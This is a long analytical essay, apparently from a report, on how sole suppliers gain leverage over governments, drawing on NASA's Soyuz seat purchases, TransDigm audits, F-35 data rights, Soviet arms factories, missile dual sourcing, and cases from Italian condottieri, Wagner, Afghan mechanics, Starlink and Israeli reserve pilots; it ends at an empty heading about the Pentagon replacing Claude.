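Purchasing records show what suppliers charged governments that could not buy elsewhere, whereas laboratory experiments have students bargain over a few dollars. A high price alone is weak evidence of hold-up power, because the product may be expensive to make. The records are useful when the buyer's alternatives changed but the product stayed much the same, or when auditors could see the supplier's costs.

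### Seats on the only spacecraft

The clearest price series comes from space travel. NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, and until 2020 its astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), NASA bought 70 seats on Soyuz flights between 2006 and 2020 for about $3.9 billion.

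| Seats | Price per round trip ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Cheapest | 21 |
| Average of the first 58 | about 50 |
| Five bought through Boeing from 2017 | 75 |
| Average of the last 12, for use after 2017 | 80 |
| Most expensive | 86 |

Russia's cheapest seats for American astronauts were for 2007 and 2008, when the Shuttle was still flying. Business Insider's *Here's how much it now costs for American astronauts to ride* reported that Russia sharply raised the price as soon as NASA grounded the Shuttle.

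Inflation explains little of the increase in seat prices. US consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 2008 and 2020, which would have added about $4 million to the price of a $21 million seat. The rouble lost more than half its value against the dollar, which should have made a Russian spacecraft cheaper in dollars, although Russian wages and prices rose too.

The spacecraft changed little, but the seats NASA bought may have become more expensive for Russia to supply. Russia usually kept two Soyuz capsules at the station so that six people could live there. When it expected NASA to stop buying seats, it planned to halve its flights from 2020. NASA's later payments therefore probably covered whole rockets that Russia would not otherwise have launched, which cost more than providing a spare seat on a flight already planned.

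The Soyuz seats that NASA bought from Boeing suggest that scarcity also affected prices. Boeing got the right to sell them in a settlement with the Russian company that builds the Soyuz, so it did not have to recover the cost of building a spacecraft. It still charged about $75 million a seat, presumably because NASA had no cheaper way to get its astronauts to the station.

NASA had planned to have American replacements ready by 2015, but Congress gave the programme less money than NASA requested in its early years, and both contractors then had technical problems. The inspector general calculated in 2016 that meeting the original date would have spared NASA close to $1 billion in payments for 2017 and 2018, according to Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion*. The net saving would have been smaller, because NASA would have had to pay for American flights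 instead.

NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon, one of the replacements, in 2020. The inspector general had estimated its price at about $55 million a seat, compared with $86 million for the Soyuz, according to *Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon*. In 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to swap seats without payment. This fits the idea that Russia's high prices depended on NASA having no alternative. But the swap also gave each side a backup, so we cannot infer from it what a Soyuz seat would have sold for.

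### Spare parts with one maker

Russia's costs were private, but auditors have seen those of TransDigm, an American company that buys firms specialising in aircraft parts that nobody else makes. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) covers 153 Pentagon contracts for 107 parts from January 2017 to June 2019. The auditors concluded from the company's cost figures that it had made at least $20.8 million in excess profit. The contracts were worth $38.3 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Defense Briefing* (2022), so the Pentagon paid more than twice what the auditors considered reasonable.

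The law requires contractors to disclose their costs only on contracts above a certain value, and more than 95% of TransDigm's contracts were below it. Pentagon buyers asked for cost data on 26 of the parts and received it for two. They had to rely on other checks, such as comparing each price with what the Pentagon had paid before. This comparison cannot reveal an excessive price if the earlier price was also excessive.

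The DoD Office of Inspector General found in an earlier audit that TransDigm had made $16.1 million in excess profit on 46 parts it sold for $26.2 million. At least five buyers told the auditors that they had to accept the company's price because they needed a part urgently. The Pentagon would rather overpay for a part than wait for it, because a grounded aircraft costs far more than a valve or a latch.

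The Pentagon depended so heavily on TransDigm because it already owned aircraft that needed these parts. TransDigm did not break an agreement, since nobody had promised the Pentagon lower prices.

TransDigm replied that the audit had found no wrongdoing and had misleadingly presented its profits as a percentage of cost instead of revenue, according to BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*. Profits can look much larger as a percentage of cost. The chair of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in January 2022 cited excess profits on individual parts ranging from 68% to 3,850%. If these are percentages of cost, they equal about 40% and 97% of revenue. Both methods give the same dollar amount for the Pentagon's overpayment, which depends on what the auditors regarded as a fair profit.

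The company refunded the $16.1 million identified in the first audit. The second audit is poor evidence for the chair's complaint that the company had not changed its behaviour. The inspector general published the first audit in February 2019, and the second covers contracts that ended only four months later, so most of the prices criticised in it probably predate the publicity. Both audits also covered a company that Congress already suspected of overcharging, so the Pentagon probably pays smaller markups to other sole suppliers.

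### Repairs that need the maker's drawings

A government could ask another firm to copy an overpriced part if it had the drawings and the right to share them. That right usually depends on who paid to develop the part. The Pentagon has unlimited rights to designs developed entirely with public money, and narrower rights to those a company developed at its own expense. It also has unlimited rights to the data needed for operation and maintenance, but this category excludes detailed manufacturing data, which some repairs require.

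In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three levels of technical data. The first is little more than sketches, and the second is detailed enough to build prototypes. Only the third lets a competent manufacturer duplicate the part without help from its original designer.

Suppose a second firm could start producing a part in six months if it had the third level of data. Without that data, the same firm, with the same machines and skills, would need another 18 months to measure the original, draw it and test copies. If each month without the part cost the air force $10 million, the delay would add $180 million to the most the air force would pay the original maker.

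GAO reported in 2014 that the F-35 fighter programme had no strategy for intellectual property, and the programme did not release one until July 2025. By 2026 the Pentagon was operating more than 800 of the aircraft. A GAO study covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that military depots could repair only 44 of 68 core components, and that the Pentagon did not expect them to be able to repair all 68 until 2027. The three causes were missing technical data, low priority for funding and heavy reliance on contractors.

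According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, a newer plan to improve the F-35's maintenance does not address the missing data, which belongs to the contractors. Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had implemented 14 of GAO's 46 recommendations on F-35 maintenance since 2014.

GAO also looked at the F/A-18 fighter, the Stryker armoured vehicle, the Littoral Combat Ship and the Virginia-class submarine. Officials said that reliance on a single supplier could raise costs and lengthen repairs, and that they had few remedies once a system was in service. GAO chose these programmes partly because they had known problems with data rights, so the findings don't show how common such problems are. The findings also rest on what officials said, not on a comparison of prices with and without the data.

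One remedy is to buy the data rights before choosing a contractor, while several firms still want the work. But officials can't be sure then what data they will need in 30 years. If they ask for everything, they may pay for data they never use, and some companies may refuse to bid.

### Stalin's weapons factories

Soviet factories kept their leverage over the army even though the state owned them and could order them to hand over their drawings, and Stalin could have their managers executed. *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* (Harrison and Markevich, 2008) documents this from the archives of the Soviet defence ministry, the defence industry and the Communist Party's inspectors.

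In 1938 Factory No. 145, the only supplier of a lubricator for artillery, refused a defence contract because it was rebuilding its workshop. Meanwhile, it began selling the unique equipment for making the part. When the defence ministry asked the government to force factories to accept its orders, the government usually did nothing.

The state had paid for the factories' equipment, so a manager who lost the army's business lost no investment of his own. The ministry therefore had less to threaten him with than a ministry in a capitalist country would have had.

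In *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons*, Harrison and Markevich (2007) model the factories' usual tactic, cutting quality, as a game. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ministry has 110 to spend and a good tank costs 1. Any factory will make it low-quality tanks, which cost 0.8 each but are worth only 0.6 of a good tank in battle. If the ministry spends everything on these, it gets the equivalent of 110 × 0.6/0.8 = 82.5 good tanks. It could instead spend 10 on finding a factory able to make good tanks and buy 100 of them with the remaining 100.

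Once the ministry has spent the 10, the factory can deliver worse tanks. If the ministry refused them, its remaining 100 would buy low-quality tanks worth only 75, so it would accept anything worth more than that. But if it had expected to end up with so little, it would never have searched for a better factory.

By 1940 the ministry had more than 20,000 officers in the factories to check quality. For example, they might reject every bad tank but let a factory deliver only 85 good ones and report making 100. The ministry would still do better than it could without inspections, and the factory would save the cost of 15 tanks. Harrison and Markevich found that officers often helped factories conceal shortfalls in this way, with their superiors' knowledge and approval. Reports of bribery were rare.

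Stalin's threats did not prevent this, because he could punish only what he could verify. Missing tanks were easy to count, but an officer might know that an engine was badly made without being able to prove it. Neither side wanted Stalin to intervene, so both hid the deal from him.

During the war, the front badly needed commanders, but the ministry three times rejected proposals to transfer many of the inspectors to the fighting. This suggests that it expected quality to fall without them.

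The archives also show that defence plans missed their targets more often and by wider margins than civilian plans, even though defence had first claim on materials. Harrison and Markevich conclude that neither planning errors nor supply shortages can explain the gap. Their interpretation is plausible, but open refusals may have been rarer than the documents suggest, because a quarrel is more likely to leave a record than a smooth delivery. The suppliers' leverage made Soviet forces more expensive and smaller than planned, but their weapons were still good enough to win the war.

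### Second sources for American missiles

The Pentagon has tried to weaken its missile suppliers' leverage by hiring two companies to make the same missile, an arrangement called dual sourcing. General Dynamics developed the airframe of the Tomahawk cruise missile, and McDonnell Douglas developed its guidance system. In 1982 the programme office began arranging for each company to produce the complete missile, so each had to learn the other's half of the work.

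We cannot measure how a second maker affects price by comparing missiles that have one maker with those that have two, because the Pentagon does not choose at random which missiles get a second. Suppose an ordinary missile costs 100 from its only maker. A troubled one would cost 130 from one maker, but the Pentagon adds a second and pays 115. Dual sourcing would appear to have raised the price by 15, when it actually lowered it by 15. If the Pentagon instead chose missiles that were already getting cheaper, the comparison would overstate the savings from dual sourcing.

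In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, Lyon (2006) used records that follow tactical missiles over several years to study when the Pentagon added a second supplier and how this affected what it paid. He found that it did so more often after the first supplier had shown problems with quality control, and more often where the two companies would find it hard to collude. The first supplier's failure to cut costs did not explain the choice. After correcting for these differences, he found that dual sourcing significantly reduced what the government paid.

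This is the best statistical evidence that a second source limits what a supplier can charge. But the correction depends on how well the model accounts for the Pentagon's reasons for choosing each missile, and a statistically significant saving may still be small. Poor quality prompted the change, and Soviet factories also skimped on quality.

Lyon's earlier paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, shows more clearly how long the savings take to appear. It covers 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production. For missiles with simple guidance, dual sourcing had no significant effect on costs. For complex ones, it sped up learning but sacrificed some economies of scale, and on average it had lowered unit costs by its seventh year. Lyon left open whether these savings would cover the cost of transferring the technology to the second company.

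Smaller studies have found mixed results. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) examined five subsystems of the Sidewinder missile and found that the first supplier cut its prices faster after a second one entered. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four missile programmes and concluded that the government had lost money on all of them. Both findings can be true, because a supplier's price cuts may save the government less than the competition costs.

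### What a second source costs

A second supplier needs its own tools and tests, and splitting the orders gives each company less practice. Suppose each doubling of a factory's total output lowers its average cost by 15%, and a single factory could make 2,000 missiles for an average of $200,000 each. Two factories making 1,000 each would have an average cost of about $235,000 per missile. If the second set of tools cost $50 million, that would add $25,000 per missile, for a total of about $260,000.

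If a sole supplier would have charged $300,000, dual sourcing could save the government up to $40,000 per missile. If it would have charged $250,000, dual sourcing would cost the government at least $10,000 more per missile. The government therefore must estimate how much its supplier would overcharge, and the supplier may not provide the figures, as TransDigm's customers discovered. Dual sourcing would compare better if competition sped up learning, as Lyon found for complex missiles. But in *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) used a theoretical model to find that a second source is often of limited value.

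A monopoly can be the better choice when dividing work between two suppliers would reduce what they learn from experience. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, then the only competitors for large American government satellite launches, combined their rocket businesses. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) estimates that the government gained from the merger because experience with one rocket improved the other. It also estimates that SpaceX's later entry brought the government significant gains and doubled the chance that the merged company would develop a cheaper rocket. These estimates come from a model whose rate of learning was set partly from industry sources, and the estimated gain from the merger depends on the assumption that experience with one rocket improved the other. SpaceX also brought a cheaper technology,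 so its success doesn't isolate the effect of having a second supplier.

A government determined to keep a second supplier can become dependent on that supplier too. NASA's second source for crew flights has been very expensive. In 2014 NASA awarded contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Two years later, it agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices for four missions, partly to avoid a gap in flights and partly to keep Boeing in the programme. Boeing's own delays had contributed to the expected gap, and the company had asked for more than its contract allowed. The NASA Office of Inspector General judged $187 million of the payment unnecessary and noted that NASA had not given SpaceX a chance to propose a solution.

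Boeing's Starliner capsule will probably not be certified before 2027, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. NASA has spent another $17 million to move up SpaceX flights in its place. It still needs to buy more flights to keep the space station fully crewed until 2030, and SpaceX is currently the only American company that can sell them.

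This does not mean that NASA should have hired only one company. In 2014 Boeing had the longer record in human spaceflight, and the inspector general thinks this made NASA overconfident in the company. If NASA had paid for just one capsule, it might well have chosen Boeing's and still be depending on the Soyuz today.

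## Case reports: forces and services that could not be replaced quickly

Purchasing records usually show the price but not the bargaining behind it. Accounts of particular disputes can show what a provider threatened to do and how the government protected itself afterwards. Italian cavalry captains, a Russian mercenary company, aircraft mechanics in Afghanistan, the operator of a satellite network and Israel's reserve pilots all did work for which a government could not quickly find a replacement. Not all of them asked for something in return, and some who did got nothing.

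### Hired captains in Italy

Between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, most Italian city-states came to rely on hired soldiers. Captains, known as condottieri, signed a contract, or *condotta*, to supply a set number of men for a few months. Niccolò Machiavelli later called mercenaries "useless and dangerous" (quoted in *The golden age of mercenaries*) and blamed them for Italy's subjection to foreign powers. In *The Prince* he argued that a bad captain would lose the war and a good one would use the army for his own ends. Francesco Sforza, a captain who became ruler of Milan in 1450, fits the second case. The University of Oxford's *Swiss Mercenaries* also mentions commanders who changed sides or left in the middle of a battle.

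Heavy cavalry was the hardest force for a city to supply for itself. Anderson (2007), in *Contracting for Force*, explains that stronger bows had forced riders into heavier armour, which required more horses, more helpers and long practice. Townsmen could earn more from trade, and cities were often on bad terms with the rural nobles who might otherwise have served.

Unlike most suppliers, the captains could rob their customers. Early contracts lasted two or three months, the length of a campaigning season. When the cities dismissed the companies, they joined into bands large enough to threaten the cities. Anderson describes the resulting bargain in general terms, which invented numbers can illustrate. If a band could seize wealth worth 100 and fighting it would cost the city another 40, hiring the band at any price between 100 and 140 would leave both better off.

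Mercenary companies raided Siena's territory about 37 times between 1342 and 1399, according to *Mercenary Companies and the Decline of Siena*, Brian Ditcham's review for De Re Militari of a book by the historian William Caferro. The ransoms were among the city's largest single expenses ever. Caferro concluded from Siena's accounts that resisting the companies, even successfully, cost more in the long run than paying them. Ditcham disputes this, arguing that Siena tended to hire second-rate commanders at top prices in moments of panic and never tried keeping a first-rate captain and his men in its service.

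Much of this was extortion by outsiders rather than hold-up, because a company that had never worked for Siena had no agreement to exploit. But a loyal employee could later become an extortionist. Florence hired the German captain Gottfried Roher in 1334 on a six-month contract and kept renewing it for 20 years. In 1354 he joined a company that extorted a large bribe from Florence and other cities.

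*The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (Caferro 2017), the source for Roher's 20 years of service, uses the city's payrolls to revise Machiavelli's account. Florence employed its captains for four to six months at a time so that officials could review them and dismiss the poor ones, but it often rehired the good ones for years. Of the 40 mercenary captains in its 1351 army, 22 had worked for the city before. By 1376 the figure was 33 of 45, most of them with at least five years' service. A captain who expected another contract had future income to protect, which is the restraint Klein and colleagues describe.

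Florence could also find other captains quickly. In December 1369 it lost most of its army in a battle at Cascina, near Pisa. It soon hired three German captains with 170 or more lances each (a lance was a knight, a squire and a page). By its next war, five years later, it preferred small contingents because it feared the effect on the army if a large one deserted. It also raised much of its infantry from its own countryside.

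A rival bidder could be as dangerous to an employer as a greedy captain. In 1364 Pisa's hired army reached the walls of Florence. Florence saved itself by bribing an English company and a German band in that army, so Pisa lost much of its army when it had the most to gain from it. John Hawkwood, the commander, was one of the few who refused the money.

Other cities tried to bind captains with longer contracts. By the mid-fifteenth century, a contract usually ran for six months, with six more at the city's option, and Anderson notes that a year plus an optional year was not uncommon. Cities also gave leading captains land. According to De Re Militari's review of *Mercenaries and their Masters*, the historian Michael Mallett found that these relationships became more stable as states improved their administration and captains settled into local society. He blamed Italy's loss of independence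 on its political divisions, not on the mercenaries.

Mallett also found that Florence was the least faithful of the major states in its dealings with captains, which made both sides suspicious. Mercenaries' pay was often late. A captain who had already recruited and equipped his men was exposed to hold-up too, because he could not easily recover that expense elsewhere mid-season.

Anderson found that cities came to rely more on hired troops, although theory predicts that such costly dealings would push them to raise their own. In his figures for Florence, Milan and Venice, hired cavalry forces between 1321 and 1390 were on average about 5.5 times as large as the cities' own, a much higher ratio than before. He argues that unemployed companies were so dangerous that even a bad contract was safer than none. *The Golden Age of Mercenaries* argues that Venice kept its citizen army because it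 was politically stable, while unstable cities such as Florence switched to mercenaries. Both explanations suggest that a city with enough money and men might still be unable to replace its hired force with one of its own.

### Wagner and the Russian state

The Wagner Group, a private military company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, led Russia's assault on the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut from the summer of 2022 until May 2023. American officials estimated in early 2023 that it had about 50,000 men in Ukraine, about 40,000 of them convicts. Wagner had recruited the convicts from prisons by promising pardons after six months, and it used them in assaults with extremely heavy losses. The regular army was short of infantry and at first had nothing comparable.

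Wagner and the Russian state depended on each other. Wagner relied on the Defence Ministry for artillery shells, and President Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023. During the battle, the state came to rely less on Wagner. Prigozhin announced in February 2023 that Wagner had stopped recruiting prisoners, and the ministry began recruiting them for its own assault units.

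Prigozhin's ultimatum of 5 May 2023 was the closest he came to hold-up. In a video, he stood among the bodies of his men, blamed the defence ministry for a shortage of shells, and threatened to withdraw from Bakhmut on 10 May. Two days later, he said the ministry had promised him all the ammunition he needed, and his men stayed. He soon complained that only a small part of it had arrived. Outsiders could not check the deliveries, so it is hard to tell whether he was demanding shells the ministry already owed him or using the battle to get more than Wagner's share.

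Wagner announced the capture of Bakhmut on 20 May and began handing its positions to regular troops a few days later. On 10 June, with the battle over, the Defence Ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. This would have put Wagner under Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu. Prigozhin, who had been insulting Shoigu for months, refused to sign.

On 23 June Prigozhin accused the defence ministry of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his men held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. He demanded that Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, come out to meet him. A column drove towards Moscow, and Wagner shot down several Russian aircraft. The column turned back about 200 kilometres from the capital after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus negotiated a settlement. Shoigu and Gerasimov kept their posts. Prigozhin obtained a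 promise that the authorities would drop the charges against him and let him go to Belarus.

The order to sign contracts gave Wagner three weeks' notice that it would lose its independence. By then the state needed Wagner less, but Wagner still had its weapons. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers are most likely to rebel in this position. Prigozhin's personal feud with Shoigu probably mattered too, and a less reckless leader might have signed the contract.

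Russia's Defence Ministry said in July 2023 that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, along with Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. Some Wagner fighters signed contracts with the army or the National Guard, and a new Defence Ministry force called Africa Corps took over much of the company's work in Africa. Replacing Wagner in Africa took longer than replacing it at Bakhmut. In Mali, where Wagner had its own ties with the ruling officers, the company did not announce its departure until June 2025.

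### The Afghan air force without its mechanics

Afghanistan's air force depended on foreign mechanics who never tried to exploit their position. The United States spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghan military aviation from 2010, according to *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). In the 2020 financial year, the United States set aside about $700 million for contractors to maintain and supply the aircraft.

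Afghan mechanics could look after the older Russian-designed helicopters, but they did much less of the work on the aircraft that America had supplied:

| Aircraft | Share of maintenance by Afghans, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% |
| C-208 and AC-208 light aircraft | 40% |
| C-130 transport, A-29 attack aircraft, MD-530 and UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | 30% or less |

On paper, the air force had 745 of the 770 mechanics it needed. But Pentagon auditors had found in 2019 that about 1,100 of the 1,538 people listed in maintenance jobs either lacked certification or were listed only for accounting reasons. A new mechanic needed English lessons, 600 hours of basic training abroad and then 18 to 24 months of work before taking the next course. Commanders of the special forces' air wing expected their Mi-17 mechanics to need about six years to switch to the Black Hawk.

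The war also slowed this training. Many contracts required the foreign mechanics to teach Afghans, but commanders needed aircraft for combat, so the contractors spent their time on repairs. Their work, even when good, did little to shorten the time needed to replace them. In May 2020 American advisers estimated that the air force would be fully capable by 2026, two years later than their previous estimate. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) puts self-sufficiency at 2030 or later.

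In February 2020, Washington agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors within 14 months. The mechanics therefore left under a deal that did not include the Afghan government, not because Kabul had rejected a demand. In January 2021, SIGAR recommended that American and NATO commanders finish a plan for keeping the aircraft in service if the contractors had to leave. All three commands that received the recommendation agreed with it. According to AviationPros' *Afghan Air Force Won't be Combat Effective 'Within Months' if Advisers Leave*, another inspector general's report warned that the air force was "completely dependent" on the contractors and could not keep any type of aircraft fit for combat for more than a few months without them.

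On-site contract maintenance for the Afghan Air Force ended in May 2021. *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that 77% of its Black Hawks were ready to fly in April and May, but only 39% in June. Readiness of the AC-208 fell from 93% to 63%. The air force carried out 491 attacks on the Taliban in June as American support shrank. American officials began setting up a spare-parts depot in a third country, and 25 helicopters were already under repair abroad.

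In the formula for the maximum concession, these figures mean the fallback still supplied about half the normal Black Hawk service and two-thirds of the AC-208 service. The formula assumes a constant fallback, but this one was shrinking. Crews flew the remaining aircraft harder and inspected them less often, so more aircraft broke down. Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* quotes a former senior Afghan officer as saying that any aircraft that had battle damage or needed maintenance stopped flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* adds that the force had enough trained pilots but too few skilled mechanics.

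The Afghan government fell in August 2021. According to VOA, SIGAR's interim finding was that the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors was the most important factor. But that decision also reduced American airstrikes, which had reached 7,423 in 2019, and destroyed Afghan soldiers' morale. SIGAR also blames President Ashraf Ghani's frequent replacement of commanders and the Taliban's skill in negotiating surrenders. Given these other causes, nobody can say how much longer the government would have survived if the mechanics alone had stayed.

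The Americans could not easily get the Afghan government to follow their rules, even while it depended on them completely. Afghan officials often used the special forces' aircraft for ordinary transport, so the American-led command withheld $582,306 over such flights between August and November 2018. In January and February 2020, ordinary transport still made up 48% of the unit's flights. The Americans could have grounded the aircraft, but that would have helped the Taliban. A provider that has the same enemy as the buyer may be unable to carry out its strongest threat.

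### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX sent thousands of terminals to replace communications that the Russians had destroyed. Ukrainian troops began using them to operate drones and direct artillery. SpaceX and other donors, including the US and Polish governments, shared the cost.

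In September 2022 SpaceX wrote to the Pentagon that it could not keep funding Starlink service in Ukraine indefinitely. It asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which it estimated at more than $120 million for the rest of the year and almost $400 million for the following 12 months. Soon after the letter became public in October, Elon Musk said that SpaceX would continue to provide the service for free, and he withdrew the request. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for the service.

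SpaceX knew its service was indispensable when it asked for payment, but the request is weak evidence of hold-up. The company had never promised years of free service, and a company bearing part of the cost of a war has good reason to ask a government to pay. The later contract does not show whether the price included a premium for Ukraine's dependence.

The more serious case came in February 2025, when Washington was pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals. Shalal and Roulette reported for Reuters, in *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink after President Volodymyr Zelensky rejected a first proposal. They relied on three unnamed sources, one of whom said American officials had told Ukraine it faced an imminent shutoff unless it reached a deal. The White House, the Pentagon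 and SpaceX did not immediately respond to their questions.

The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal* added Musk's denial of the report. In March he wrote that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with its policy, and that he would not use them as a bargaining chip. If the sources were right, the US government made a threat that Starlink's owner publicly disowned. Musk was also advising President Donald Trump at the time, so Ukraine could not be sure that he and the government were independent of each other. Ukraine also had to weigh his assurance against his past conduct, since Shalal and Roulette note that he had curtailed its access at least once, in the autumn of 2022.

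Ukraine signed a minerals agreement on 30 April 2025. It created a jointly run investment fund and did not oblige Ukraine to repay earlier aid, although Trump had demanded $500 billion in mineral wealth as repayment. We cannot tell how much Starlink influenced what Ukraine still conceded. In March, Washington had also applied larger and better-documented pressure by suspending arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week.

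The reported threat sped up the search for a second source. The French company Eutelsat was in talks with the European Union about serving Ukraine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU* (2025). Eutelsat had about 600 satellites in low orbit, compared with Starlink's 7,000, but said it matched Starlink's coverage and delay times in Europe and could quickly equip "the most critical missions". Troops also needed new terminals, and in April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 in Ukraine, whereas Starlink had tens of thousands. Eutelsat could have connected headquarters within weeks, but drone crews along the front would have waited much longer.

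### Israeli reserve pilots

Israel's air force relies on reservists for many of its combat missions. Many of its reserve pilots fly more often than the law requires, because they need regular practice to stay qualified. They can stop these extra flights without breaking the law, and the air force would need years to train replacements.

In January 2023 the government of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed to reduce the power of the courts. Early in March, 37 of the 40 reservists in a squadron of long-range F-15 fighters said they would skip a day of training in protest. Defence Minister Yoav Gallant warned on 25 March that the dispute was endangering national security, and Netanyahu announced his dismissal the next day. After mass demonstrations and a general strike, Netanyahu paused the legislation on 27 March, and he later kept Gallant in his post. The reservists' protest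 may have contributed to the pause, but so may the strike, which had closed the main airport and much of the economy.

The government returned in July with a narrower bill that would stop judges from overturning government decisions they considered unreasonable. On 21 July more than 1,100 air force reservists, including over 400 pilots, announced that they would stop volunteering if parliament passed it without broad agreement. Parliament passed the bill on 24 July by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote.

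Whether this was hold-up depends on how one interprets the original agreement. The pilots made their service conditional on a change in policy, and no one had granted them a say in legislation. But many argued that they had volunteered to serve a democracy and that the government was changing those terms. They wanted no money or privileges for themselves.

The pilots' skill was scarce enough to give them leverage, but withholding it hurt the country only slowly. Pilots can soon make up a missed week of training, but after missing several months they cannot safely fly difficult missions. The harm would have come well after the vote, but Netanyahu's coalition partners might have brought down the government at once if he had given way again.

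The government could also expect most of the pilots to return in a war, and they did. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, reservists who had suspended their service reported for duty. McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts such loyalty when a threatening enemy appears. This loyalty also weakens peacetime threats to refuse service, because a government has little to fear from a refusal that would end when fighting began.

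The Supreme Court struck down the law on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. The air force later became less tolerant of political statements by its reservists. In April 2025, almost 1,000 serving and retired air force members called for the return of Israeli hostages from Gaza even if it meant ending the war. The air force said it would dismiss the active reservists who had signed. They had not refused to serve, and only a small share of the signatories were still active, so dismissing them harmed the force much less than losing 400 pilots would have.

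### The cases side by side

The replacement times in the table are rough. Only the Afghan figures come from official estimates.

| Case | Hard to replace | Replacement time | Demand | Result | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian captains | Heavy cavalry | Short if other captains were available, years for a citizen force | Pay, and ransom from cities they threatened | Often paid | Rehired reliable captains, split commands, lengthened contracts |
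| Wagner | Assault infantry | Months at Bakhmut, about two years in Mali | Shells, then continued independence | A promise of shells, but no independence | Absorbed the men and divided the work |
| Afghan air force | Aircraft mechanics | Five to nine years from 2021 | None | None | Sought repairs and parts abroad, then collapsed |
| Starlink | Satellite links and terminals | Weeks for some users, much longer for the front | Funding in 2022, reportedly minerals in 2025 | A Pentagon contract, then a minerals deal with other causes | Looked for European alternatives |
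| Israeli pilots | Trained combat pilots | Years | Withdrawal of a bill | A possible part in the March pause, but nothing in July | Passed the bill |

Payments were not consistently larger where replacement took longer. Afghanistan would have needed the longest to replace its provider, and the provider asked for nothing. Italian captains were much easier to replace, but they collected large sums because a dismissed company could attack the city. The formula for *M* counts only what a government loses while its defence is missing, but a government with an armed provider also has to count the damage that the provider could do.

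Leverage also depends on how soon a refusal causes harm. A Starlink shutoff would have disrupted drone operations within minutes, whereas the Israeli air force could have managed without some of its reservists for weeks. The formula treats the monthly loss *v* as constant from the first day, so it would overestimate the pilots' leverage at the time of the vote.

Of the demands in the table, Prigozhin's ultimatum over shells and the reported threat over minerals look most like hold-up, but both have serious flaws as evidence. Prigozhin may have been asking only for what the ministry owed him. Reports of the minerals threat rely on unnamed sources, and the threat did not come from the company that supplied the service.

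### Why well-known cases overstate hold-up

Journalists and historians write about disputes but seldom about routine contract renewals. Suppose that 100 governments each depend on one provider and that 10 of the providers make a threat. If writers cover nine of those threats but only three of the 90 quiet relationships, a reader will find 12 cases, 75% of which involve a threat, even though only 10% of the providers made one.

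Four of these five cases became well known through a threat, a raid or a mutiny, and the Afghan one through the fall of a state. American officials told SIGAR that any modern air force will always need some contractor support, so most air forces depend on contractors as the Afghan one did, though to a lesser degree. Hardly anyone studies the air forces whose contractors keep working.

Judgements of mercenaries in Italy can depend heavily on which records a historian uses. A writer looking for treachery would cite 1354, when Gottfried Roher joined the company that extorted money from Florence. The city's payrolls also record the 20 years in which he took his wages and kept his contract. Caferro viewed the mercenaries more favourably largely because he counted all the captains on a payroll, including those who did nothing memorable. But payrolls are biased too, since a captain who had betrayed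 the city was less likely to appear on the next one.

Statistics drawn from the same stories have the same problem. Anderson's analysis of Italian armies uses only about 50 troop counts from three historians, and he acknowledges that they had picked the figures to illustrate particular points. His finding that cities hired more cavalry when hiring was most troublesome could therefore partly reflect which armies the historians chose to describe.

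A set of well-known cases can also leave out concessions, including those that a government makes before anyone asks. It is particularly likely to leave out threats that worked in private. Prigozhin made his demands in public videos partly because private appeals had failed, and the Israeli pilots published theirs to pressure parliament. A supplier that got what it wanted by talking privately to the minister would have had no reason to publish anything.

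A fairer sample would include governments that depended on a single provider, whether or not a dispute followed. Researchers could list every military service that a government bought from a single provider in a given year, then follow each contract for a decade and record changes in price, quality and terms. But governments often keep such contracts secret, and there might be no contract to find for a company like Wagner, which the Russian state long denied any connection with.

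## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

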